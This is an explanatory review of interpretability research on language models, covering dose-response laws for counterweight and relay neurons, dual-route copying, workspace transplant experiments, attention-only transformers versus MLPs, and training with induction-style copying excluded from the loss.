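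They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in Rome". They then measured what they call the verdict margin, which is the average score of the correct verdict's tokens minus the average score of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of this margin.

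Write $a(x)$ for a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ for its activation on the partner. The midpoint $m$ and the contrast $\Delta$ are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

and the experimenter sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$ it takes the midpoint, which no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one. At $\lambda = -1$ it takes the partner's value and so signals the wrong verdict.

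Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose, $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict more strongly than the partner's value would. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts gives a dose near zero on average, but not for every pair. Both methods therefore apply doses that vary between prompts and that the experimenter hasn't chosen.

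### A neuron that seems to switch on

With the core set to some dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of a later unit $r$, such as an MLP neuron or one direction in an attention head's output. They replaced the unit's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A positive contribution $E_r$ means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they found that

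$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through this unit, and in which direction. The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes from information that reaches it by other routes. A unit with a negative slope works against the core and is called a counterweight, while a unit with a positive slope passes the core's signal on and is called a relay.

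One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B raises the scores of "false" and similar words. Its fitted constant is about −0.39, and its fitted slope is about −0.40.

| Dose | State of the core | Constant | Slope × dose | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| −1 | Wrong signal | −0.39 | +0.40 | +0.01 |

Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40. The neuron still opposes the correct verdict, but less strongly, because part of its opposition depended on that signal. If an experimenter only removed the core and looked for what changed, the neuron would seem to have switched on and made up part of the loss.

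A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B looks even more like a backup. Its average contribution rose from −1.07 in the intact model to +0.54 when the core had the partner's value. On true statements, the margin in that state was 1.55, and replacing this neuron's activation as well lowered it to 1.08, so the neuron accounted for almost a third of the remaining margin. However, the core was now signalling the wrong verdict, so a neuron that always pushes against the core would also push towards the right one.

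### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that come after the core, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportions may not hold for other units, because they picked units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

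They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at ½ and −½. The line typically missed the new values by 9 percent of the unit's range. The share of their variance it explained ranged from 65 percent in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama. At doses below −1 the response levelled off, so they claim the law only between −1 and 1.

The slopes also had some basis in the weights. A unit's slope tended to be steeper if the direction it reads from the residual stream was close to the direction the core writes in, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This alignment can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the unit's ordinary contribution as with its slope. Still, it supports the claim that training had already built the connection.

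The experiments covered one task, at the single position where the model outputs its verdict. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes checked, but that figure applies to swapping the core's value. Deleting a component shrinks the residual stream more, so Rushing and Nanda's result for deletions still holds.

### Does a straight line rule out a takeover?

If a unit switched on only when the core's signal was nearly gone, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. But the measured contributions already changed between doses of 1 and ½, where most of the signal remained, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units.

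It is weaker evidence that the relationship is a straight line. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict the results fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found that joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new values with about a quarter of the line's squared error. The measurements are also averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements, so they could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair.

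A smooth response can still be a takeover. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has a fitted constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, which puts its contribution at almost zero in the intact model. The contribution rises to 0.095 when the core loses its signal, and it would reach 0.19 with the wrong signal. The neuron counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but like the backup heads Wang and colleagues described, it contributed almost nothing to the verdict until the core lost some of its signal.

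Ahmad and colleagues also returned to those heads. They varied the dose on two name movers in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences with the names exchanged, and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover, and the next steepest was −0.13. They conclude that the reported backup occurs when a connection already active in the intact model is released.

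That is convincing for the negative name mover, which subtracts less when there is less to subtract. The slope alone doesn't settle the question for the backup heads, five of which followed the law. A head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model and more as the name movers fail has taken over part of their work, even if it does so gradually. The iterative inference hypothesis also predicts a negative slope, because a head that always supplied half of what was still missing from the answer would trace a straight downward line.

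The law accounts for how these parts respond, but several kinds of part can follow it. To interpret a small ablation effect, an experimenter needs to know both the unit's slope and its contribution in the intact model. If that contribution was negative, the ablation reduced the unit's opposition. If it was near zero, the unit took over after the ablation. If it was already positive, both routes were in use before the ablation.

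### Two ways to copy a sentence

A second route is easier to recognise if it produces a different output. In an experiment on copying, the routes were distinguishable because one copies exact tokens and the other copies meanings.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. To find concept induction heads, they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the model repeats the word, a head that copies only the next token raises the probability of "w". They looked for heads that at that point also raise the probability of "ax", assuming that such heads carry the whole word.

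They found little overlap between the heads that scored highest on each measure. They then gave the models lists of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which the models had to continue by repeating the words or giving their translations, synonyms or antonyms. For each kind of list, they replaced the outputs of one group of heads with averages over unrelated text. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7B.

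| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Hardly affected |
| Copy English words | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Hardly affected | Accuracy falls |

Copying English words gives the pattern in the first three rows of the opening table. Testing only that task would suggest that both groups are unnecessary, but the other tasks show that each group is needed when the other can't perform the task.

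When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama-2-7B and asked it to copy a full sentence, it kept the meaning but changed the wording. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Asked to copy a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent one-line version. The researchers compare this to a form of dyslexia in which a patient read "canary" as "parrot".

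Such paraphrases are hard to explain as random damage. They suggest that the remaining heads passed on the meaning of the text, and that the model then had to generate its own wording. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the outputs of 80 concept-copying heads between translation prompts. When they inserted the outputs from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model output the Chinese word for "child".

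This shows that the heads carry meanings when the model translates. For copying, the evidence that both routes run in the intact model is less direct. When the intact Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", its token-copying heads attend to "window", the word's first token, while its concept-copying heads attend to "ane", its last. The concept-copying heads therefore attend to the word even when the token-copying heads are present. But attention doesn't show how much they contribute to the output, since the token-copying heads may be enough to determine it.

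The separation is also less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept-copying heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the token-copying heads also harmed translation, and the paraphrases were much poorer. Pythia was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

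### A channel the model can do without but still uses

An experimenter can show that a model uses a route it doesn't need by changing what the route carries instead of deleting it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu designed a test of this kind in November 2026. They wanted to check a claim from a theory of consciousness that separate processes use information broadcast through a shared workspace, so they built small language models whose modules communicate through one.

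In the main models, one module has the facts about who holds each object, and another has the facts about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs information about who has the football. The experimenters run the model on one set of facts, then replace the message in the workspace with the message from a second set, called the donor.

| | Original facts | Donor facts |
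|---|---|---|
| Who holds the football | Jeff | Bill |
| Where Jeff is | Room | (not needed) |
| Where Bill is | Hospital | Kitchen |

If the location module does not use the new message, it outputs "room". If the message already contains the donor's answer and the module only copies it, it outputs "kitchen". If the module takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own memory, it outputs "hospital". "Hospital" is not the correct answer for either set of facts, so the model can produce it only by combining the two.

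In four models where the workspace was the only link between the modules, the transplant produced the combined answer in 97.2 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the transplant. Deleting the messages lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, which also showed that these models depended on the workspace.

He and Wu then trained two models with a second link between the modules. During training, they set the workspace to zero in half of the examples, so the models learned to work with either link. They also tested two models of a different design, in which a single module could read all the facts and didn't need messages.

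| Model | Answers lost when the workspace was zeroed | Outputs changed by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| One module reads everything (two models) | 31 of 2,048 (1.5%) | 0 of 2,048 |
| Two links, model 1 | 22 of 512 (4.3%) | 76 of 512 to the combined answer (14.8%) |
| Two links, model 2 | 6 of 512 (1.2%) | 134 of 512 to the combined answer (26.2%) |

In the transplant test, the content of the workspace influenced over a quarter of the second two-link model's answers, and none of the answers from the models that could do without messages. Deletion alone had wrongly suggested that this two-link model needed its workspace slightly less than those models did. Noise of matching size moved only 3 and 2 outputs to the combined answer in the two-link models, so the transplant's effect came from the message and not from general disruption.

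They also tested whether the message affected the answer through the location module's memory queries. When they kept the donor's message but restored only the module's original queries, the original answer returned. When they kept the original message but inserted only the queries that the donor's message had produced, the changed answer appeared. Both tests succeeded in 305 of the 309 cases where the transplant had changed the output.

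### Why replacing a message works where deleting it fails

When both links carry the same information, they support the same answer. Deleting one reduces the support for that answer but doesn't introduce a competing answer. Replacing the message makes the links disagree, and the output then depends on which has more influence. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the workspace adds 2 to the score of the place it supports and the other link adds 1.

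| | Score of "room" | Score of "hospital" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both links intact | 3 | 0 | Room |
| Workspace deleted | 1 | 0 | Room |
| Other link deleted | 2 | 0 | Room |
| Workspace names Bill instead of Jeff | 1 | 2 | Hospital |

The workspace supplies two-thirds of the support in the intact model, yet deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. The score would drop from 3 to 1, which is one reason to record scores as well as answers. But scores can also understate the workspace's contribution if the other link adds more when the workspace is empty, and He and Wu's training gave their models ample opportunity to learn this.

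The inference works in only one direction. If the workspace added 1 and the other link added 2, the other link would outweigh the replaced message and the model would still answer "room", even though the workspace was contributing. So the 436 and 378 outputs that didn't move to the combined answer in the two-link models are not evidence that the workspace was idle. These models had also received only matching messages or an empty workspace before, so their response to conflicting messages may not reflect how much weight each link has when the messages agree.

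The choice of donor also matters. He and Wu trained two more models that differed only in their training data. One learned to repeat a finished answer from the workspace, and the other learned to look the answer up. When the donor's answer and the combined answer were the same word, as in an ordinary patch, patching switched both models to that word every time. When the two answers differed, the first model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the second gave the combined answer in all 512.

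All of these models are tiny and have known links, so He and Wu also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first wrote a name and later had to look up that name in a table of codes. Replacing the name's internal representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, they could both undo the change and reproduce it by altering only how the answer position attended to the table. Altering random positions in the same way worked in 2 of the 72. The name was still in the text, so the model had other ways to obtain it, which may be why many answers didn't change.

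## Training a language model without any MLPs

Training a model without MLPs from the start shows what attention can learn to do alone, and it avoids the disruption of deleting MLPs from a trained model.

### Building an MLP out of attention heads

In principle, a transformer doesn't need MLPs at all. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that attention heads can reproduce an MLP exactly if its nonlinear function is the SiLU:

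$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The proof works because a softmax over two options can produce the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

An MLP's output is a sum over hidden units, each with a key $k_u$ and a value $v_u$. Write $z = m_i \cdot k_u$ for the match between one unit's key and the vector at position $i$. Huben and Morris build a head that does the work of this unit:

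1. Add a "bias token" to the text, with the same vector in every prompt.
2. Mask the attention so that each ordinary token can read only itself and the bias token.
3. Set the query and key weights so that the token's score with itself is 0 and its score with the bias token is $-z$.
4. Set $W_{OV}$ so that the head copies $z\,v_u$ from the token itself and nothing from the bias token.

The softmax then gives the token's own position a weight of

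$$a_{\text{self}} = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the head's output is $a_{\text{self}}\, z\, v_u = \text{SiLU}(z)\, v_u$, exactly what the hidden unit would have added. For $z = 2$, the token gives itself a weight of 0.88 and the output is $1.76\,v_u$. For $z = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the output only $-0.24\,v_u$. One such head for each hidden unit reproduces the whole MLP. The same method closely approximates two other common functions, GELU and ReLU.

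Replacing MLPs with attention heads is impractical because it takes so many heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and Huben and Morris calculate that it would need another 49,152 per layer to replace its MLPs. Each new head is tiny, but together they would probably run more slowly than the MLP, partly because the model would compute many attention scores that the mask then discards.

The mask is also unusual, since ordinary language models let each token attend to everything before it. The weights can reproduce the effect of this mask if the residual stream also contains a separate marker for every position, but in GPT-2 this would require adding a constant of more than a billion to some weights. Huben and Morris prove that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, and they expect such a model to train badly.

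Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already tried a more practical version in 2019. They removed the MLPs and gave each attention head a set of learned "persistent" vectors that it could read regardless of the text, much like the bias token. The model still performed well, but the persistent vectors restored the MLPs' capacity in another form, so the experiment didn't show how well a model performs with ordinary attention alone.

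### Three changes at once

Ndubuaku and colleagues tested ordinary attention without persistent vectors or bias tokens. They deleted the MLP from every block and trained the resulting models from scratch.

Deleting the MLPs changes the number of parameters, the computation per token, and the number of nonlinear steps between input and output all at once, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026), which concerns models that locate objects in images, gives a small example. A decoder with four ordinary blocks has 4.74 million trainable parameters, but only 2.64 million without its MLPs. If the smaller one does worse, it may lack something only MLPs can do, or it may just be too small. An attention-only decoder with eight blocks has 4.75 million parameters, so it can help to tell these explanations apart, but it needs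 more computation than the original four-block decoder.

Ndubuaku and colleagues therefore compared one attention-only model with three ordinary ones, each matched to it in a different respect. All four have vectors of width 512. Compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per training token, and loss is in nats on text held out from training.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Compute | Loss | Lead over attention-only |
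|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24.1M | 0.40 | 2.069 | |
| With MLPs, equal depth | 20 | 87.1M | 0.72 | 1.598 | 0.470 |
| With MLPs, equal compute | 9 | 43M | 0.39 | 1.806 | 0.263 |
| With MLPs, equal parameters | 4 | 24.1M | 0.20 | 2.065 | 0.0055 |

(The last row leaves out one unstable run. Its lead is the average over pairs of runs, so it differs slightly from the difference between the losses shown.)

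At equal depth, the model with MLPs assigns the correct next token about 1.6 times the probability that the attention-only model does (geometric mean over tokens). The factor is 1.3 at equal compute, and at equal parameter count the advantage is about half a percent.

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes computation but no weights. An attention-only model therefore has fewer parameters than a model with MLPs that uses the same amount of computation. In the equal-parameter comparison, the attention-only model performs about twice as many operations per token.

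Ndubuaku and colleagues don't treat any one comparison as the fair one. The equal-compute result matters most to someone who wants the best model for a given amount of training compute, and it clearly favours MLPs. The equal-parameter result bears more directly on whether MLPs do something that attention can't learn. It suggests that more attention layers could provide most of what the MLPs contributed.

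### How firm the small gap is

A difference of 0.0055 nats is small enough that the details of training matter. Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, since the best rates differed by a factor of two with one of their optimisers. They also trained two versions of the same model that should have been mathematically equivalent, and the losses differed by 0.0015 nats, just over a quarter of the 0.0055 difference.

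Ndubuaku and colleagues ran the equal-parameter comparison three times with different random seeds. In two pairs of runs, the model with MLPs led by 0.0055 and 0.0054 nats. In the third, the model with MLPs became unstable near the end of training, and the attention-only model finished 0.049 nats ahead. They exclude the unstable run from the headline figure, which is therefore based on two pairs.

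The gap also shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion, with separate models trained for each budget. At a fixed budget of 31.5 billion tokens, it stayed near 0.02 nats across models with 16 to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings. In the smallest pair, however, the attention-only model did better by 0.045 nats. The other model had only two layers, which Ndubuaku and colleagues think was too few.

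The four-layer model in the main comparison may have had the same problem, though less severely. Ndubuaku and colleagues tried attention-only models with 8, 20, 32 and 48 layers and the same total number of parameters, and 20 layers worked best. All three of the main models with MLPs had a width of 512. A narrower model with more layers might have performed better with 24 million parameters, which would have made the gap larger than 0.0055.

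In the experiment, even 48 attention-only layers trained without trouble. Earlier theory had shown that the vectors at different positions become nearly identical in a deep attention stack, which might have made such a model impossible to train, but that analysis left out the residual stream. Normalising queries and keys before comparing them did matter, because without that step the 20-layer model's training failed completely.

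The 20-layer attention-only model can't be making up for its missing MLPs by rebuilding them with Huben and Morris's construction, which requires one attention head for each hidden unit. The four-layer model has 8,192 hidden units in its MLPs, while the attention-only model has 160 heads in total.

### Where the remaining gap lies

If MLPs hold most of a model's stored associations, removing them should do the most harm where the preceding text gives little help in predicting the next token. This is easy to check in the training corpus, which consists of synthetic documents, each with a question, written reasoning and an answer, separated by special tokens. The table shows the attention-only model's loss minus the equal-parameter model's loss on each part, in nats per token, so negative numbers mean that the attention-only model did better.

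| | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 5.8% | 57.2% | 35.9% | 100% |
| Gap after 31 billion tokens | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Gap after 105 billion tokens | 0.038 | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.0025 |

After 31 billion tokens, the gap per token was about five times as large on the questions as on the whole document. But the questions are a small part of the text, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the total gap. After 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model still trailed only on the questions.

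About 99.9 percent of the documents used for these figures were also in the training data, because the held-out text lacked the necessary labels. This explains how the attention-only model can be slightly ahead here and slightly behind in the main comparison. Both models had seen the documents equally often, so the contrast between the parts is still informative, though Ndubuaku and colleagues give no margins of error for it.

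A question comes at the start of a document, so the model has little earlier text to read. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that the MLPs' remaining advantage is recalling associations from the weights when the model can't get the answer from the context.

They prove that if an attention-only model reads just one token, its computation is linear, apart from the rescaling done by normalisation. A softmax over one option always gives a weight of 1, so attention is nonlinear only when there is more than one token to compare. MLPs are nonlinear at every position. An attention-only model could therefore do badly on the first few tokens even if it stored as many associations as a model with MLPs.

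Some of the results fit this second explanation better. The corpus includes memorisation exercises, whose answers should depend heavily on stored knowledge. The attention-only model was behind on those answers after 31 billion tokens but ahead after 105 billion. It could evidently retrieve stored knowledge when the context contained a question. Both explanations could be true, though, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

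Two benchmarks seem to support the original account. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the model with MLPs scored 13.4 percent and the attention-only model 11.1 percent. On SciQ, where the answer to a science question is in an accompanying passage, the attention-only model scored higher, with 74.2 percent to 66.1 percent. But LAMBADA doesn't simply measure how much MLPs can store, since the 87-million-parameter model also scored only 11.1 percent, despite having far more MLP capacity and by far the lowest loss on the training corpus.

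### Predictions that failed and one that held

Ndubuaku and colleagues recorded eight predictions before making the measurements. They wrongly expected the gap to be largest on the answers to memorisation exercises, as the idea of MLPs as memory suggests. They also wrongly expected the two architectures to respond differently to repeated text. When they limited the training set to 2 million documents, so that each appeared about 18 times, neither architecture lost more than about 0.01 nats. Part of a third prediction also failed, because learned gates on the sublayers made no difference to performance.

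After the first failure, they revised their account from memorised answers to tokens with little context, and tested it by predicting the result of a new experiment. Ordinary web text contains many words that the preceding text does little to determine, so the gap should be wider there than on the synthetic documents. They predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats for a pair of models with equal parameter counts trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measured a gap of 0.040.

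This is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results, but the predicted range was easy to satisfy. At about the same amount of training, the gap on the synthetic corpus was about 0.02, so the lower end of the range would have meant almost no change. The fairer comparison is between 0.02 and 0.04, a doubling. However, web text is also harder to predict, and as a share of the total loss the gap rose only from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. The test also used only one pair of models.

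After training on web text, the attention-only model in the same pair scored higher on LAMBADA, at 20.3 percent against 18.1, which is an awkward result. Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA tests recall only for models trained on very different text, and that a model trained on similar text can work out the last word from the passage. That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test. If a benchmark can measure either storage or the use of context, depending on the training data, it is easy to decide which one it measures after seeing which architecture scored higher.

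### Which weights keep growing

An attention-only model must still store associations somewhere. Ndubuaku and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weight matrices at different stages of training. They measured each matrix's stable rank, which is calculated from its singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$\text{stable rank}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Stable rank roughly counts how many directions a matrix uses substantially. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If all three values are 3, the stable rank is 3.

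In all the models, the stable rank of the query and key matrices, which control what tokens a head reads, settled within the first quarter of training. The stable rank of the matrices that write into the residual stream kept rising until the learning rate began to fall near the end of training. This happened to the second MLP matrix in models with MLPs, and to the attention output matrix, the second half of $W_{OV}$, in attention-only models.

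Ndubuaku and colleagues infer that a model without MLPs stores facts in the attention output matrix instead. This fits with Chen and colleagues' two-layer recall model, which had to store the noise association in its attention weights when it had no MLPs. But the evidence from stable rank is correlational. A rising rank shows that a matrix writes in more directions, but those directions may not hold facts. A more direct test would be to truncate the matrix and measure which predictions get worse, as the LASER experiments did.

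### Small models and one independent comparison

All of these models are tiny by current standards, with at most 87 million parameters, and all but one pair were trained on the same synthetic corpus. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that the gap shrinks with more training and stays level as models get larger, but they tested the two trends separately. They expect a wider gap for larger models trained on text that requires more stored knowledge. All of them work at the company Cactus Compute and suggest using attention-only models on devices with little memory, so they may have a commercial interest in the result. They released their code and checkpoints.

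Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result for slightly larger models in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*. They compared a 122-million-parameter attention-only model with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both trained on web pages, by measuring their loss on text from other sources. The attention-only model had a higher loss on Wikipedia articles (4.19 nats against 4.13) and LAMBADA passages (4.42 against 4.32), but a lower loss on a standard set of news articles (5.52 against 5.75).

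The attention-only model must have more or larger layers than the model with MLPs, because GPT-2 without its MLPs would have only about 68 million parameters. The paper is therefore wrong to describe the two models as identical apart from the MLPs, and this is another comparison at roughly equal parameter counts. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that MLPs add only marginal gains, but their results support that only for a model with extra attention in place of the MLPs. They also found that MLPs sped up training, which is consistent with the gap that Ndubuaku and colleagues saw shrink as training went on.

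### Learning induction without MLPs

These comparisons measure overall loss, so they don't show whether models with and without MLPs compute the same thing in the same way. Induction is a good test case because it is simple enough to trace through every layer.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. It received a list of items, each followed by its label, and then had to give the label of one item from the list. In the trained model, the first layer copies each item to its label's position, and the second retrieves the label with the matching item. These two steps form an ordinary induction head. The output layer then predicts the retrieved label.

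To study how training produces these steps, Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the model in which all weights start at zero. They proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Only three of the 19 ended up large, one for each step. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster, so the other 16 were not helping it to develop.

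The three steps appear in reverse order. The model first learns to output whatever its second layer retrieves, which at that stage is an average of everything in the list. Training then rewards retrieving the right label, and once the model begins to do this, the first layer learns to attend to the preceding item. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs.

Induction heads also form without MLPs when a model is trained on natural text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examines a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Two of the eight heads in its first layer attend to the preceding token, and two of the eight in its second layer are induction heads.

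So a model can learn induction with attention alone. Ordinary transformers may also compute induction this way and use their MLPs for something else, but this result doesn't establish that they do.

### The route through the first MLP

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports a counterexample. The model has two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and reads sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence follows one of a fixed number of tables, which give the probabilities of the next symbol based only on the current one. When trained on 1,024 tables, the model learned to look back at every earlier occurrence of the current symbol and estimate what usually follows it. This is a form of induction that averages over all the matches instead of copying from one.

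To find the route, Gibson and colleagues treated the model as a network of links between components. They replaced the value of each link in turn with its average over 512 sequences (mean ablation) and measured how much the predictions changed.

The second attention layer needs three things to perform induction. In the trained model, all three came mainly from the first MLP, whereas in the usual account the layer gets them without an MLP.

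| What the second attention layer needs | Source in the usual account | Main source in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The current symbol, to search for | Embedding | First MLP |
| The symbol before each position, to match against | First attention layer | First MLP |
| The symbol at each matching position, to copy | Embedding | First MLP |

The first MLP receives the current symbol from the embedding and the preceding symbol from the first attention layer. It writes a new vector that represents the pair, which the second attention layer reads. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP may be removing noise or putting the pair into a more convenient form.

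The model learned to use the route through the MLP even though the direct links were available throughout training, since the embedding and the first attention layer's output both stay in the residual stream. This route was more than a backup, because averaging out its links changed the predictions substantially even with every other link open. Gibson and colleagues also averaged out all the links they had judged unimportant at the same time. The remaining circuit still reproduced the model's predictions reasonably well, and removing any one of its links made the predictions worse.

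Gibson and colleagues note that an induction head doesn't need the first MLP. In separate experiments, they trained a two-layer transformer without it and a heavily simplified model with no MLPs, and both formed induction heads. Disabling the first MLP in the original trained model would badly impair its induction, even though models trained without that MLP learn induction easily.

The circuit shows that a model's ability to learn a task without MLPs is weak evidence about how a model with MLPs performs that task. Because the circuit comes from one small model at one point in its training, it doesn't establish that induction in large language models usually passes through an early MLP.

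In the same architecture, the first MLP also had a use that plain averaging couldn't replace. When the training data contained only 32 tables, the model memorised them. It worked out which table the sequence came from and recalled that table from its weights, instead of looking for matches to the current symbol. The first MLP turned each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, the second attention layer averaged those vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combined the average with the current symbol to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from a sequence that followed another table, the model predicted according to that table.

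The first MLP has to be nonlinear for this to work. If the vector for a pair were just the sum of one part for the first symbol and one for the second, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs. A long sequence that repeats ABAB would then look the same as one that repeats AABB, since both are half A and half B, even though only the second contains the pair AA. A nonlinear function can give AA a vector of its own, so the average reflects how often that pair occurs.

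## Training with another route closed

An experimenter can restrict a model during training without removing a component, by no longer rewarding a behaviour, freezing some of the weights, or blocking part of the training signal.

| Closed route | Method | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Copying repeated text | The loss skips tokens that copying would predict | Other in-context learning grows out of induction heads |
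| Learned attention | Query and key weights, or the attention weights themselves, stay random | Attention has to be trained |
| Mixing of neighbouring tokens | Mamba trains without its short convolution | Mamba needs this mixing to look up pairs |
| Preparation for later tokens | Later losses can't change how earlier positions compute | Models compute things in advance |

### Removing the reward for copying

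Induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that these heads drive in-context learning in general. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more in trained models, but also found signs that some of these start out as induction heads. Induction might therefore still be a necessary stage of training, and removing heads from a finished model can't test whether it is.

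Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it with a method they call Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss skips every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context:

$$\text{skip } x_j \text{ if } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j$$

If "green tea" appears twice, the loss skips the second "tea". It still counts the "tea" in a later "black tea", because an induction head couldn't have predicted it from "black".

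The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which skipped 31.7 percent of the tokens. The models then read 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. The Hapax model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. As a control, the researchers trained a third model that skipped the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model scored 93.5 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the Hapax model.

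To test other kinds of in-context learning, they used 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. When a task has few possible answers, the correct one often appears among the examples, so they also ran each task with no example sharing the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
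|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classification and multiple choice (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With the usual examples, the two models' results differed by a statistically significant amount on 22 tasks, and Hapax did better on 13. With the answer excluded, they differed significantly on 28 tasks, and Hapax did better on 26. In that second test, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. Yet only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that one head developed gradually. These abilities can therefore develop without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues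 observed.

Their measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, also depends mostly on copying. When Şahin and colleagues counted only texts where copying could predict neither token, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement.

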